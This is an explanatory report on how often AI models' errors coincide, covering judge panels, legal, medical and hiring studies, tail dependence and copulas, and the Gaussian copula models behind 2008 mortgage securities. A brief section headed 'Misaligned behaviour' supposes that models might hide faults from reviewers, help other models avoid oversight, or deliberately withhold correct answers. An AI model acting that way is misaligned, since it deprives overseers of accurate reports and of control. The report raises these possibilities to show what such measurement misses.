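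| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The vote beat the best judge on only one test, by 0.2 percentage points. Six of the judges each made the MNLI vote less accurate, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro alone would have raised the vote's accuracy by 1.3 points. Giving more weight to accurate judges helped very little.

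The panel is no longer current. It included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, and its newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3, are from 2025.

### Hard items and disputed labels

To test whether difficulty explains the correlation, Kohli also sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors among the items within each group. This preserves each judge's error rate at each level of difficulty but removes any other link between the judges. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty measured this way accounts for only a small part of the correlation.

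However, human disagreement is only a rough guide to which items are hard for language models. People may all agree on an item that is hard for every model, and items within each of the three groups still vary widely in difficulty. By Kohli's calculation, the vote fell short of an independent panel's, and difficulty explained 6.8% of that shortfall with three groups and 13.5% with ten. A measure of what is difficult for models would probably explain more.

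A more serious objection is that some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous items. Of the 51 items that all nine got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the label that counted as correct. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the same answer as the panel. On many of these items, the models agreed with a large minority of people, which is hard to call a failure.

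Disputed labels explain only part of the correlation, which is lower but still substantial when the labels are clear. Among the 334 items on which people agreed most, a third of the total, all nine judges were wrong on 5, or 1.5%. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators chose the same label, Kish's number was 2.67, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.30.

Wrong answer keys cause the same problem in tests. If 2% of a test's official answers are wrong, two perfect models will both be marked wrong on exactly those questions. Their measured ρ will be 1, and if each question has only one right answer, their "wrong" answers will always match. As models improve, flawed questions make up a growing share of their recorded errors, so old tests may overestimate the correlation between the best models. Ding cites a GPQA question whose official answer is B but to which all four models answered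 D, and warns that a minority of the items seem ambiguous or mislabelled.

Kohli found that human panels had Kish numbers between 4.0 and 5.8, about twice those of the model judges. But Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels for each item from the pool of a hundred, and the same annotators determined which label was correct. If most of them misread an item, their mistake would count as the right answer. The test therefore largely hid the errors that people shared but not those that the models shared, so the comparison probably exaggerates how independent people are.

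### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The models included recent ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and older ones, such as Cohere's Command R. Their accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and averaged about 75%.

The most popular answer among the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, well above the average model but 6.2 percentage points below the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The weaker models alone cannot explain the shortfall, because if models with these accuracies failed independently, a majority would be right on about 98% of the questions. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This figure may not be comparable with Kim and colleagues' rates, which are for pairs of models. If it is the share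 of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, four failing models that split three to one would count as 75%, even though only half of the pairs match.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 were wrong on only five. Someone who can recognise a correct answer would therefore do about as well with three independent models as with these 15. The five failures may still overstate how much the models' weaknesses overlap. One question referred to a document the models did not have, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a disputed legal doctrine. On the other two, the right answer was "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose a more concrete option.

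### Applicants whom every model rejects

Kim and colleagues also studied joint rejection in hiring. They had 20 models from five companies rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated 20 firms that were filling the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, all 20 would reject only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of them. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get no interview. With a different model at each firm, about 20% of applicants got no interview, which is roughly the rate that five or six firms ranking at random would produce.

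This directly measures how slowly joint rejection falls as models are added, but a rejection is not necessarily a failure, because some applicants are unsuitable for the job and 20 excellent recruiters would all reject them.

Kim and colleagues also estimated each model's errors by subtracting a human rating from the model's rating. Between models from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. But any mistake in the human rating shifts both models' differences in the same direction, which raises the correlation. If two models and the human rater all made independent errors of the same size, the correlation would still be 0.5. The correlation between the models' own errors may therefore be much lower than 0.65.

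An applicant who gets no interview in this simulation might still find a job, since firms would keep looking until they filled their posts. Kim and colleagues also simulated this longer process, with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each had one vacancy. When all the firms used the same model, they wanted the same applicants, who could then choose among many offers. Successful applicants therefore ended up, on average, at firms they liked better. But applying to more firms helped less. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job when all the firms used the same model, compared with about seven times as likely when the firms ranked applicants at random.

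### What lowers the correlation

Models from the same developer tend to make more similar errors, but the size of the effect differs between leaderboards. Kim and colleagues found that on Hugging Face's leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate at which two models' wrong answers matched, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points.

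In Kohli's panel, choosing judges from different developers did not guarantee a low correlation. The two pairs from the same developer had an average ρ of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the other pairs, but two pairs are very little evidence. The three highest correlations were all between models from different developers: 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.59 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and 0.56 for Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The lowest was 0.16, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout.

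Turkmen and colleagues found a larger difference on yes-or-no medical questions, where the latent correlation r was about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family of models and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. For two models that each fail one time in five, an r of 0.75 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.50, and an r of 0.45 to about 0.26. Two models from one family would then both fail on 12% of questions and two from different families on 8%, compared with 4% if their failures were independent. On MMLU, the difference was smaller, with r at about 0.8 within OpenAI's models and 0.6 to 0.7 between families.

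Models from different developers may also be closely related. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Those questions made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the models were related, so finding the similarity required comparing their answers.

On Helm, how often two models' wrong answers matched depended more on the models' accuracy than on whether they shared a developer. According to Kim and colleagues' regression, when two models of average accuracy from different developers are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. This rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Goel and co-authors also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this tendency is real, buyers who choose the best model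 from each developer will get less diversity than they expect. But questions with tempting wrong options or incorrect answer keys could cause part of the pattern, because an accurate model's remaining errors are more likely to be on these.

Manrique and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from weaker evidence. They grouped 15 models by how often they gave the same answers, and found that the groups reflected accuracy more than developer. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they counted shared correct answers as well as shared errors. If two models fail independently, they will agree on at least 81% of questions when each is right 90% of the time, but may agree on as few as 34% when each is right 58% of the time. Accurate models would therefore have formed a group whether or not their errors were similar.

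Tieman and Markou looked for a predictor in how models write. They gave each of their 38 models 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a pun or a title, and collected 50 replies to each. They then used a compression program to measure how many patterns two models' replies shared, since similar texts take up less space when compressed together. To exclude similarities that came only from using the same characters, they repeated the measurement with the replies' bytes shuffled and kept only the part of the original difference between replies that the shuffled measurement could not predict.

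Models whose writing differed more shared fewer failures on the ten benchmarks. The average score for shared wrong answers was 0.167 among pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among those with the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the replies showed no such pattern, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139. A buyer could compare models' writing without access to their weights or training data. However, the link is weak. After adjusting for accuracy and meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failure was −0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank. Tieman and Markou did not test whether teams of models chosen this way make fewer mistakes.

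Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels and made the judges' output more random, but the correlation ρ stayed between 0.39 and 0.40. It rose to 0.46 when the judges had to reason step by step before answering. Fortuna and Bertalanič found lower correlations in models that reasoned first, but they compared repeated runs of one model rather than a panel of different models.

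Repeated answers from one model are a poor substitute for a second model. Ding analysed 50 answers from gpt-4.1 to each GPQA question. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time.

### A stronger model or a more different one

Someone building a team of models may have to choose between a strong model that resembles the others and a weaker one that does not. Turkmen and colleagues tested this choice with 12 models and 8,366 yes-or-no medical questions. They selected teams in three ways. The first method took the most accurate models. The second also favoured accuracy, but penalised models for giving the same answers as those already chosen. The third added whichever model's answers gave the most information about the correct answer beyond what the chosen models already provided. They used four fifths of the questions to learn how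 to combine each team's answers.

The third method did best. Its team of five had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. In one typical run, it began with GPT-5-chat (83% accurate) and GPT-4.1 (82%), then added Qwen3-235B (77%), Kimi K2 (76%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (73%). Choosing by accuracy would have added GPT-4o (80%), which belongs to the same family as the first two. Adding the less similar Qwen3-235B instead was therefore worthwhile, even though it was about three points less accurate.

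The method that penalised similarity did so too heavily. After GPT-5-chat, it chose two models that were right only 66% and 67% of the time, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on about 16.9% of questions in that run, so a badly chosen team may be worse than its best member. Even the best team's error rate was only about half a percentage point lower than GPT-5-chat's. On MMLU, the third method's best team of six had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate models. The gains were modest on film reviews, where the models were much more correlated.

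When three models vote on yes-or-no questions, the third affects the result only if the first two disagree. Suppose the first two each fail on 10% of questions and both fail on 6.4%, so ρ is 0.6. They then disagree on 7.2%. If the third model is right on 70% of those disputed questions, the vote fails 8.6% of the time. If it is right on only half of them, the vote fails 10% of the time, the same as either of the first two alone. A developer choosing the third model should therefore compare candidates on the disputed questions, where a weaker model from another family may do better than a stronger model related to the first two.

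Low correlation is more valuable in a backup, as long as someone can tell when the main model has failed. Suppose the main model fails 10% of the time. If the backup also fails 10% of the time and the correlation between their failures is ρ = 0.6, both are wrong on 6.4% of questions. If the backup fails 20% of the time but ρ = 0.2, both are wrong on 4.4%. The weaker backup is better as long as its correlation with the main model is below about 0.37.

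In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, accuracy mattered more than diversity. Firms hired the best applicants when each used the latest model from one of five companies, although these models were more correlated than models chosen at random. Firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model.

### Misaligned behaviour

These studies measure mistakes in answering questions and differences from human ratings. None measures whether models from different developers misbehave on the same occasions, for example by hiding a fault from a human reviewer or helping another model avoid oversight. A model might deliberately withhold a correct answer it could give, which ordinary knowledge tests are not designed to detect.

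Models' misbehaviour could be more or less correlated than their mistakes on these tests. Two models may share a gap in their knowledge of Colombian law but have learned different values, or they may make different legal mistakes but have the same tendency to deceive, if their developers trained them with similar methods. Even if the latent correlation were the same, ρ would be lower for misbehaviour that is much rarer than these mistakes. Kohli's judges were wrong about a third of the time, while serious misbehaviour might occur once in many thousands of tasks.

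## What is tail dependence, and why does an ordinary correlation miss it?

Two variables have tail dependence if one is often extreme when the other is, no matter how strictly "extreme" is defined. An ordinary correlation can miss this because it averages over all occasions, and extreme ones are too rare to affect it much. Suppose two systems each have a hidden score and fail when it is among their own worst 0.1%, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.5. When one system fails, the other also fails 5% of the time under one common model of the scores and 26% of the time under another.

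### Copulas and Sklar's theorem

Replacing each score with its rank, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, makes it easier to study how two variables depend on each other. A score in the worst 1% becomes a number below 0.01. Each variable's ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the units or distribution of the original scores, so any pattern in the pairs of ranks comes from the dependence between the variables. A copula is a function C(u, v) that describes this pattern by giving the probability that the first rank is below u and the second is below v. It equals uv if the variables are independent, and the smaller of u and v if their ranks are always the same.

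Sklar's theorem, from 1959, states that every joint distribution splits into the variables' own distributions and a copula:

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y)),

where F(x) is the chance that X is at most x, and G(y) is the chance that Y is at most y. If both variables are continuous, only one copula fits. The theorem also works in reverse, so a modeller can choose one distribution for the cost of a system's errors and another for the length of its delays, and then join them with any copula.

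If each of two systems fails when its score is in the worst fraction p of its scores, then both fail with probability C(p, p), where C is the copula. We can therefore use a record of failures and successes to estimate the copula only at that point, and not in the part that describes rarer and worse scores.

### The definition of λ

The tail dependence λ is the limit of the conditional failure probability c = C(p, p)/p as p approaches zero, which happens as the threshold for failure moves to more extreme scores. Because c = p + ρ(1 − p), λ is also the limit of the failure correlation ρ. If λ is 0.25, the second system fails about a quarter of the time when the first one does, even if each fails only once in a million occasions. If λ is 0, that share approaches zero as failures become rarer, and statisticians call the variables asymptotically independent.

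In an extreme case, two systems can have almost no correlation despite strong tail dependence. Suppose their ranks are independent and spread evenly between 0.01 and 1 on 99 occasions in 100, and on the remaining occasion both have the same rank, somewhere below 0.01. The correlation between the ranks is only 0.03, so an analyst would probably treat the systems as unrelated. Yet whenever one is in its worst 1%, the other has the same rank, so λ is 1. The shared bad occasions contribute little to the correlation because they are rare.

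*Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 2010) describes ordinary correlation as a natural measure of dependence for variables with a joint normal distribution, or another distribution in the elliptical family, and calls for copulas to describe dependence more generally. Even within the elliptical family, correlation does not determine λ. The models behind the 5% and 26% in the opening example both belong to that family.

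Tail dependence can also reverse a practical conclusion. In *NatPar*, Assa (2026) simulated frost insurance for three regions, with capped payouts based on a weather index rather than actual damage. The cap shifts the largest and rarest losses from the insurer to the policyholders. But when Assa let the regions reach their extremes together, the capped payouts came due at the same time, and the insurer took back much of that risk. Assa notes that a correlation-based portfolio model would show neither effect.

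### λ in four families of copulas

The Gaussian copula links variables with a joint normal distribution. Its λ is zero for every latent correlation r below 1. *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II* (de Carvalho and Ramos, 2012) credits this result to Sibuya in 1960. To see why it holds, suppose the first variable is h standard deviations below its mean. The second is then rh below its own mean on average, so it has to fall a further (1 − r)h to be equally extreme. That distance grows with h, but the second variable's spread around that average does not. With r = 0.5, the extra fall is about 1.8 times the spread when the first variable is at the cutoff for its worst 0.1%, and about 3.5 times when it is six standard deviations below its mean.

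The Student t copula starts from the same two normal variables and divides both by one shared random number. This number is usually near 1, but when it is small, both variables move far from zero at once. A parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, controls how often that happens. With ν = 4, the shared number is below one half, and so at least doubles both variables, on 9% of occasions. With a very large ν, it is almost always close to 1 and the copula is practically Gaussian. Lecture notes from a university in Graz, TU Graz's *Tail dependence (contd.) and rank correlation of elliptical copulas* (2020), give the formula

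λ = 2T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − r)/(1 + r))),

where T(x) is the chance that a t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom is below x. With ν = 4, λ is about 0.25 at r = 0.5, and 0.08 even at r = 0. In the second case the two normal variables are independent, but they share the divisor, so an extreme value of one is a sign that the other is probably large as well, in one direction or the other. The t copula treats unusually good and unusually bad scores alike, and λ is the same at both ends.

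The Clayton copula links low values much more closely than high ones. Its λ is 2^(−1/θ) for low values and zero for high values, where θ sets the strength of the dependence. At θ = 1, c = 1/(2 − p), which is 0.526 at p = 0.1 and 0.503 at p = 0.01, and approaches 0.5 as p approaches zero. Demarta and McNeil (2005), in *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, report that a Clayton copula is a good practical approximation to the dependence between two t variables when both are below a very low threshold.

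A fourth family, the Marshall–Olkin copula, describes how long two systems run before they fail. Each can fail at a random time from its own separate cause, or from a common shock that stops both. An extreme value here is an unusually early failure. Over a short enough period, the two separate causes almost never both occur, so the common shock causes nearly every double failure. λ is therefore the share of each system's failures that the common shock causes, which safety engineers call the beta factor. If the two shares differ, λ is the smaller one.

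### Equal correlation, different tails

The table gives the chance that a second system fails when the first does, under several models. Each system fails when its score is in its own worst 10%, 1% or 0.1%. The t copula has four degrees of freedom.

| Failure probability (p) | Independent | Gaussian, r = 0.5 | Student t, r = 0.5 | Gaussian, r = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 38% | 38% |
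| 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.4% | 26% | 9.1% |
| Limit (λ) | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0 |

With r = 0.5, the Gaussian and t copulas give similar probabilities that the second system fails when the first does, if each system's failure probability p is 10%. At p = 0.1%, that conditional probability is nearly five times as high under the t copula as under the Gaussian, and the t copula's value has almost reached its limit as p approaches zero.

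The last column has a slightly higher latent correlation, which makes the Gaussian copula agree with the t copula at p = 10%. Both predict that a pair fails together 3.8% of the time, so no number of tests at that failure rate could distinguish them. If the developers improved each system until it failed only once in a thousand times, without changing the copula, the t copula would predict nearly three times as many double failures as the Gaussian.

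The gap between the two copulas widens with more systems. Suppose five systems each fail 1% of the time, with r = 0.5 between every pair. If they were independent, all five would fail together once in ten billion occasions. Under the Gaussian copula, they fail together about once in 13,400 occasions, and under the t copula with four degrees of freedom, about once in 1,740. Joint failure is therefore 7.7 times as frequent under the t copula as under the Gaussian, compared with 2.2 times for a pair.

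### Zero tail dependence is not independence

λ is a limit as p approaches zero, and real systems may never fail rarely enough to come near it. Under the Gaussian copula with r = 0.5 and p = 0.1%, the second system fails 5.4% of the time when the first does, which is 54 times the rate for independent systems. With r = 0.9 the figure is 44%, although λ is still zero. The t copula with r = 0 has tail dependence, but its figure at p = 0.1% is only 8%. Despite its positive λ, the t copula pair is the safer of these last two unless failures are much rarer than one in a trillion.

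Since λ is zero for every Gaussian copula, it cannot separate weak dependence from strong. Coles, Heffernan and Tawn introduced another measure for such cases in 1999. As de Carvalho and Ramos set it out, this residual measure, written χ̄, is the limit of

2 ln p / ln P(both fail) − 1

as p approaches zero. It is 0 if the systems are independent, r if they have a Gaussian copula, and 1 if they have any tail dependence. Analysts therefore report the two measures together. If χ̄ is 1, then λ gives the strength of the dependence, and if χ̄ is below 1, then λ is zero and χ̄ gives the strength.

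χ̄ also describes how fast double failures disappear as each system improves. Apart from a factor that changes slowly, the chance that both fail is p raised to the power 2/(1 + χ̄). For a Gaussian copula with r = 0.5 the power is 1.33, so making each system ten times as reliable eventually makes double failure about 22 times as rare. For independent systems it would become 100 times as rare, and for systems with tail dependence only ten times. The real figures are already close to this between p = 1% and p = 0.1%, where double failure becomes 24 times as rare under the Gaussian copula and 11 times as rare under the t.

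In the limit of rare failures, the power 2/(1 + χ̄) is also the pair's effective number of independent systems for joint failure. This number is 1.33 for two systems with a Gaussian copula and r = 0.5, and 1 for two systems with tail dependence.

Neither measure is easy to estimate, because both are limits. At p = 0.1%, the formula for χ̄ gives 0.41 instead of 0.5 for the Gaussian copula with r = 0.5, and 0.68 instead of 1 for the t copula. An analyst who saw 0.68 could easily conclude that the pair had strong Gaussian dependence and no tail dependence. An analyst who instead assumes tail dependence as a precaution may greatly overestimate how often two rare failures coincide. De Carvalho and Ramos report that statisticians often find asymptotic independence in real data, and that the classical models of joint extremes could not deal with it.

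### Rarer failures and more systems

Tail dependence, measured by λ, describes how two systems fail together as failure becomes rarer. It is easy to confuse with the floor on joint failure that a common shock creates, because both describe a danger that does not go away. The floor describes what happens as more systems are added, each with the same failure probability p, and it exists only if some condition makes every system certain to fail.

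The Clayton copula has tail dependence, but the chance that all n systems fail has no floor and falls towards zero as n grows. With θ = 1, λ is 0.5, and the chance that all n fail at p = 0.1 is 1/(9n + 1), which is 5.3% for two systems, 1.1% for ten and 0.1% for a hundred. The t copula with r = 0 also has tail dependence and no floor. However small the shared divisor is, each system still has at least an even chance of landing on the side of zero where it does not fail, so each added system more than halves the chance that all of them fail.

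A floor can also exist without tail dependence. Suppose that 5% of the time a shared condition pushes every system into its own worst 10%, but each system's position within that 10% is independent of the others'. If each system fails when it is in its worst 10%, all of them fail together at least 5% of the time, however many there are. If each fails only in its worst 0.1%, the condition makes failure more likely but not certain. When one system fails, a second fails only about 0.5% of the time, and λ is zero.

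| Model | Tail dependence (λ) | Floor at fixed p |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, r from 0 to below 1 | 0 | No |
| Student t, r from 0 to below 1 | Above 0 | No |
| Clayton | 2^(−1/θ) | No |
| Marshall–Olkin | Share of failures due to the shock | Yes |
| Shared condition, independent severity | 0 | Yes |

A copula with tail dependence can produce fewer joint failures than a Gaussian copula. In the earlier example with p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, all ten systems fail together less often under the Clayton copula (λ ≈ 0.28) than under the Gaussian copula (λ = 0).

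In a study of 67 language models, Chen first claims that any positive tail dependence makes the Gaussian model underestimate the all-wrong rate by a factor that grows with the pool. Chen later calls this explanation false and attributes the growth to questions that every model gets wrong. The study's simulations support the second explanation. When a Clayton copula with a λ of 0.71 generated the failures, the Gaussian model underestimated the all-wrong rate of 53 systems by a factor of 4. When λ was 0.84, the factor fell to 2.6, because stronger tail dependence also raises the pairwise correlation that goes into the Gaussian model. When the failures included a common shock on 5% of questions, the factor exceeded ten million.

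Chen then tried a Clayton copula on the real answers. All 67 models failed together on 5.2% of the questions in MATH-500, a mathematics test. A Gaussian copula fitted to every pair of models predicted 2.3%, and a Clayton copula with a λ of 0.69 predicted 2.6%, so allowing for strong tail dependence brought the prediction only slightly closer to the observed rate. Chen interprets the remaining gap as evidence of a common shock. That is plausible, but the 5.2% represents only 17 questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The Clayton model also treats all 67 models as interchangeable, although they range from small open models to the strongest available. Some other smooth model of difficulty might fit as well as a common shock.

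The format of a test can determine whether it can contain questions that every model is certain to get wrong. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice and then without the options, and a panel of five language models graded the free answers. Without the options, every model got the same ten questions wrong, but as multiple choice, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. A model that does not know the answer to a four-option question can still guess it a quarter of the time. If fifty models guessed at random and independently, they would all be wrong on fewer than one question in a million. People who use AI systems seldom supply options that include the right answer, so a multiple-choice test may hide a floor of shared failures that exists in ordinary use.

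### What counts as the tail for an AI system

λ has a meaning only if each system has a score that can be more or less extreme. Financial losses and river levels come with such a scale, but a right or wrong answer does not. Someone who wants to measure tail dependence between two AI systems first has to choose a scale, and the result may depend on the choice.

One candidate is how far an input is from a system's training conditions. Each system needs its own distance, since an input may resemble one model's training data and not another's. A single distance for both would make the two variables identical, so λ would be 1 by construction. Even with separate distances, λ would measure only whether the same inputs are unusual for both systems. A system may handle an unusual input well or fail on a familiar one, so the analyst would still have to check that failures become more likely as the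 distance grows.

Another candidate is the size of the error, such as how far a recommended drug dose is from the correct one. A hospital could then use λ to judge how likely the second model's dose is to be dangerously wrong when the first model's is. The analyst can calculate c for the worst 10%, 5% and 1% of errors and see whether it keeps falling or levels off.

Data on the worst cases run out quickly. With 10,000 test cases, each system's worst 1% is 100 cases. The Gaussian copula with r = 0.59 predicts that about 18 of these will also be among the other system's worst 100, and the t copula predicts 29, a difference that the test would usually detect. Each system's worst 0.1% is only ten cases, of which the Gaussian copula predicts about one will be shared and the t copula between two and three, a difference that chance could easily hide. No finite test can establish the limit itself,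 so any value of λ depends partly on assuming that the pattern continues beyond the worst cases in the data.

A copula fitted to today's systems may also not apply to improved ones. The calculations above hold the copula fixed while p falls, as though developers had only raised the threshold for what counts as a failure. Retraining could instead remove the errors that two systems share. It could also remove only the errors they do not share, which would leave their remaining failures more closely linked.

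*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) recommends copulas for continuous quantities such as completion times and costs. It applies this kind of modelling to a simulated delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Because there are few data on AI failures, Perrier suggests borrowing distributions from similar processes, such as older warehouse robots, and adding a small chance of extreme failure. This gives the modeller a distribution for each stage, but by Sklar's theorem the joint distribution also requires a copula. With few data on joint extremes, λ depends mostly on which copula the modeller chooses. A Gaussian copula with r below 1 sets λ to zero regardless of the data, as it did when banks used it to price mortgage securities.

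## What did the copula models of mortgage securities get wrong in 2008?

The models greatly underestimated how many American mortgages might default at the same time. Banks and the three main rating agencies used Gaussian copulas, which have no tail dependence, and some critics later blamed these copulas for the financial crisis. But much of the error came from the models' inputs, especially default probabilities based on years of rising house prices. Securities built out of other securities then magnified the error.

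### How a pool of loans becomes tranches

A bank can sell its loans by transferring them to a separate legal entity, which raises the money by selling investors claims on the repayments. Such a security is called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). The claims are usually divided into junior, mezzanine (middle) and senior tranches, which absorb losses in that order, each only after the previous one is used up. Donnelly and Embrechts (2010), in *The Devil Is in the Tails*, put the typical senior tranche at about 80% of the pool, so its holders lost nothing until losses passed about 20% of the pool.

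*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the arithmetic with three loans that each repay $1 or nothing. Each loan defaults with probability p = 0.1, and each of three tranches promises $1. The junior tranche defaults if any loan does, and the middle tranche defaults if at least two do. The senior tranche defaults only if all three do, so its holder is in the same position as someone with three backups.

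The first column below gives their results for independent loans. The next two use the one-factor Gaussian model, with ρ as the correlation between any two defaults.

| Chance of default | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior tranche | 27.1% | 24.8% | 20.9% | 10% |
| Middle tranche | 2.8% | 4.7% | 7.1% | 10% |
| Senior tranche | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 10% |

If we ignore interest and value each tranche at its average repayment, the senior tranche is worth 99.9 cents when the loans are independent and 98 cents when ρ is 0.3. The junior tranche's value rises from 72.9 cents to 79.1 cents. All three together are worth $2.70 in both cases, because correlation does not change the average number of defaults. Higher correlation moves average losses from the junior tranche to the other two.

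### How Li's model turned a correlation into a price

The one-factor Gaussian model was in use before anyone in finance called it a copula. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, trace it to Oldrich Vasicek, who worked it out between 1987 and 1991 for a firm that wanted to help banks swap loans. For a very large pool of similar loans, he found that the chance that more than a share x of them default is

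Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − r) Φ⁻¹(x)) / √r),

where r is the latent correlation and Φ is the normal distribution function, as before. J.P. Morgan's CreditMetrics software applied the same structure to less uniform pools in 1997, using simulation. Both models covered a single period, so they could show whether a borrower defaulted but not when.

In *On Default Correlation* (2000), David Li modelled the time until each borrower defaults. He had taught actuarial science alongside a researcher who was studying annuities that pay until both members of a couple have died. Insurers usually assumed that the two deaths were independent, although one spouse's death can make the other's more likely. The researcher and two colleagues linked the two lifetimes with a copula and found that this reduced the value of a joint annuity by about 5%. Li treated a company's default like a death and linked the default times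 of many companies in the same way. He used "default correlation" to mean the correlation between these times, which differs from both ρ and r.

To price a tranche with the one-factor version, a bank estimates the chance F(t) that each borrower defaults by time t, for example from the prices of its bonds. It then draws a hidden variable X for every borrower from the model and converts each X into the default time T at which F(T) = Φ(X). If a borrower has a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, an X of −1.64 means a default at the end of the fifth year, and a lower X means an earlier one. The bank adds up the losses in each draw, assigns them to the tranches in order, and averages over many draws. The fair interest rate on a tranche is the rate that just covers its expected losses.

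Once the bank has estimated F for every borrower and the share of each loan it would recover, it only has to choose r. Using one r for every pair of borrowers made the model fast and easy to fit. Donnelly and Embrechts report that all three main rating agencies had adopted a Gaussian copula by the end of 2004.

### Implied correlation and base correlation

In 2003 and 2004, J.P. Morgan and other banks set up markets in standard tranches based on fixed lists of about 125 companies. Traders could now run the model backwards to find the r that would produce a tranche's market price. If the model were right, every tranche of one list would give the same r, since they all depend on the same companies. But the most senior tranches always gave a higher r than the middle ones, a pattern traders called the correlation skew.

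For some middle tranches, two values of the correlation r fitted the price, and for others none did. Suppose each loan in a very large pool defaults with probability 5%, and a thin middle tranche is wiped out if more than 18% of them default. By Vasicek's formula, the chance of a wipeout is 3.2% at r = 0.2 and about 8.4% at both r = 0.6 and r = 0.8, and it falls to 5% as r approaches 1. A price that implies an 8.4% chance therefore fits two correlations, while one that implies 10% fits none, because the chance never rises above about 8.6%.

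A team at J.P. Morgan proposed base correlation to get round this. It treats a tranche that covers losses from 3% to 7% of the pool as the difference between two tranches that start at zero, one covering losses up to 7% and the other up to 3%. The expected loss on a tranche that starts at zero always falls as r rises, so at most one value of r fits each. The trader then uses two correlations to price one tranche, and a different pair for each neighbouring tranche.

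By 2005 this was the standard method at investment banks. It could match market prices exactly, but it did so by giving one pool of loans several correlations at once, which contradicts the model. A modeller interviewed before the crisis for *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) called the result "not a model but an elaborate interpolation".

### A second pool built from middle tranches

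Middle tranches were hard to sell, so banks often pooled them and divided the new pool into tranches, creating a product called a CDO-squared. For example, a bank could combine the middle tranches from three of the three-loan pools above and create three new tranches in the same way. How these new tranches perform depends on both the correlation between loans in the same pool and whether the pools share conditions.

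| Correlation between loans | New middle tranche defaults | New senior tranche defaults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23% | 0.002% |
| ρ = 0.3 within each pool, none between pools | 1.4% | 0.04% |
| ρ = 0.3 between all nine loans | 5.7% | 2.2% |

If the last row were true, a buyer who assumed all nine loans were independent would underestimate the risk of the new senior tranche about a thousandfold. A buyer who had the correlation within each pool exactly right, but treated the pools as unrelated, would still underestimate it by a factor of about 60.

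Coval and colleagues ran a larger simulation, with 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of default over five years, and investors recovered half the value of any that defaulted. The junior tranche of each pool absorbed losses up to 6%, and the mezzanine tranche absorbed those from 6% to 12%. The senior tranche absorbed the rest, so it lost money only if at least 25 bonds in the pool defaulted. With a stated correlation of 0.20 within pools and none between them, the mezzanine tranches took a loss in about 2% of cases and earned the lowest investment-grade rating. The senior tranches almost never lost money and earned the top rating, AAA.

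Coval and colleagues then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided the pool at the same 6% and 12% points. The new mezzanine and senior tranches, which made up 94% of this second pool, both earned AAA, the highest possible rating, even though the underlying bonds were below investment grade.

These ratings were fragile. When the chance that a bond defaulted rose from 5% to 7.5%, the bonds' own ratings fell only slightly, but the second pool's mezzanine tranche fell from AAA to around BBB. At 10%, it lost half its expected payoff and dropped off the rating scale. The original senior tranches lost only 0.01% of their expected payoff but were still downgraded to around A. Raising the correlation from 0.20 to 0.60 cut the expected payoff of the second pool's mezzanine tranche by a quarter.

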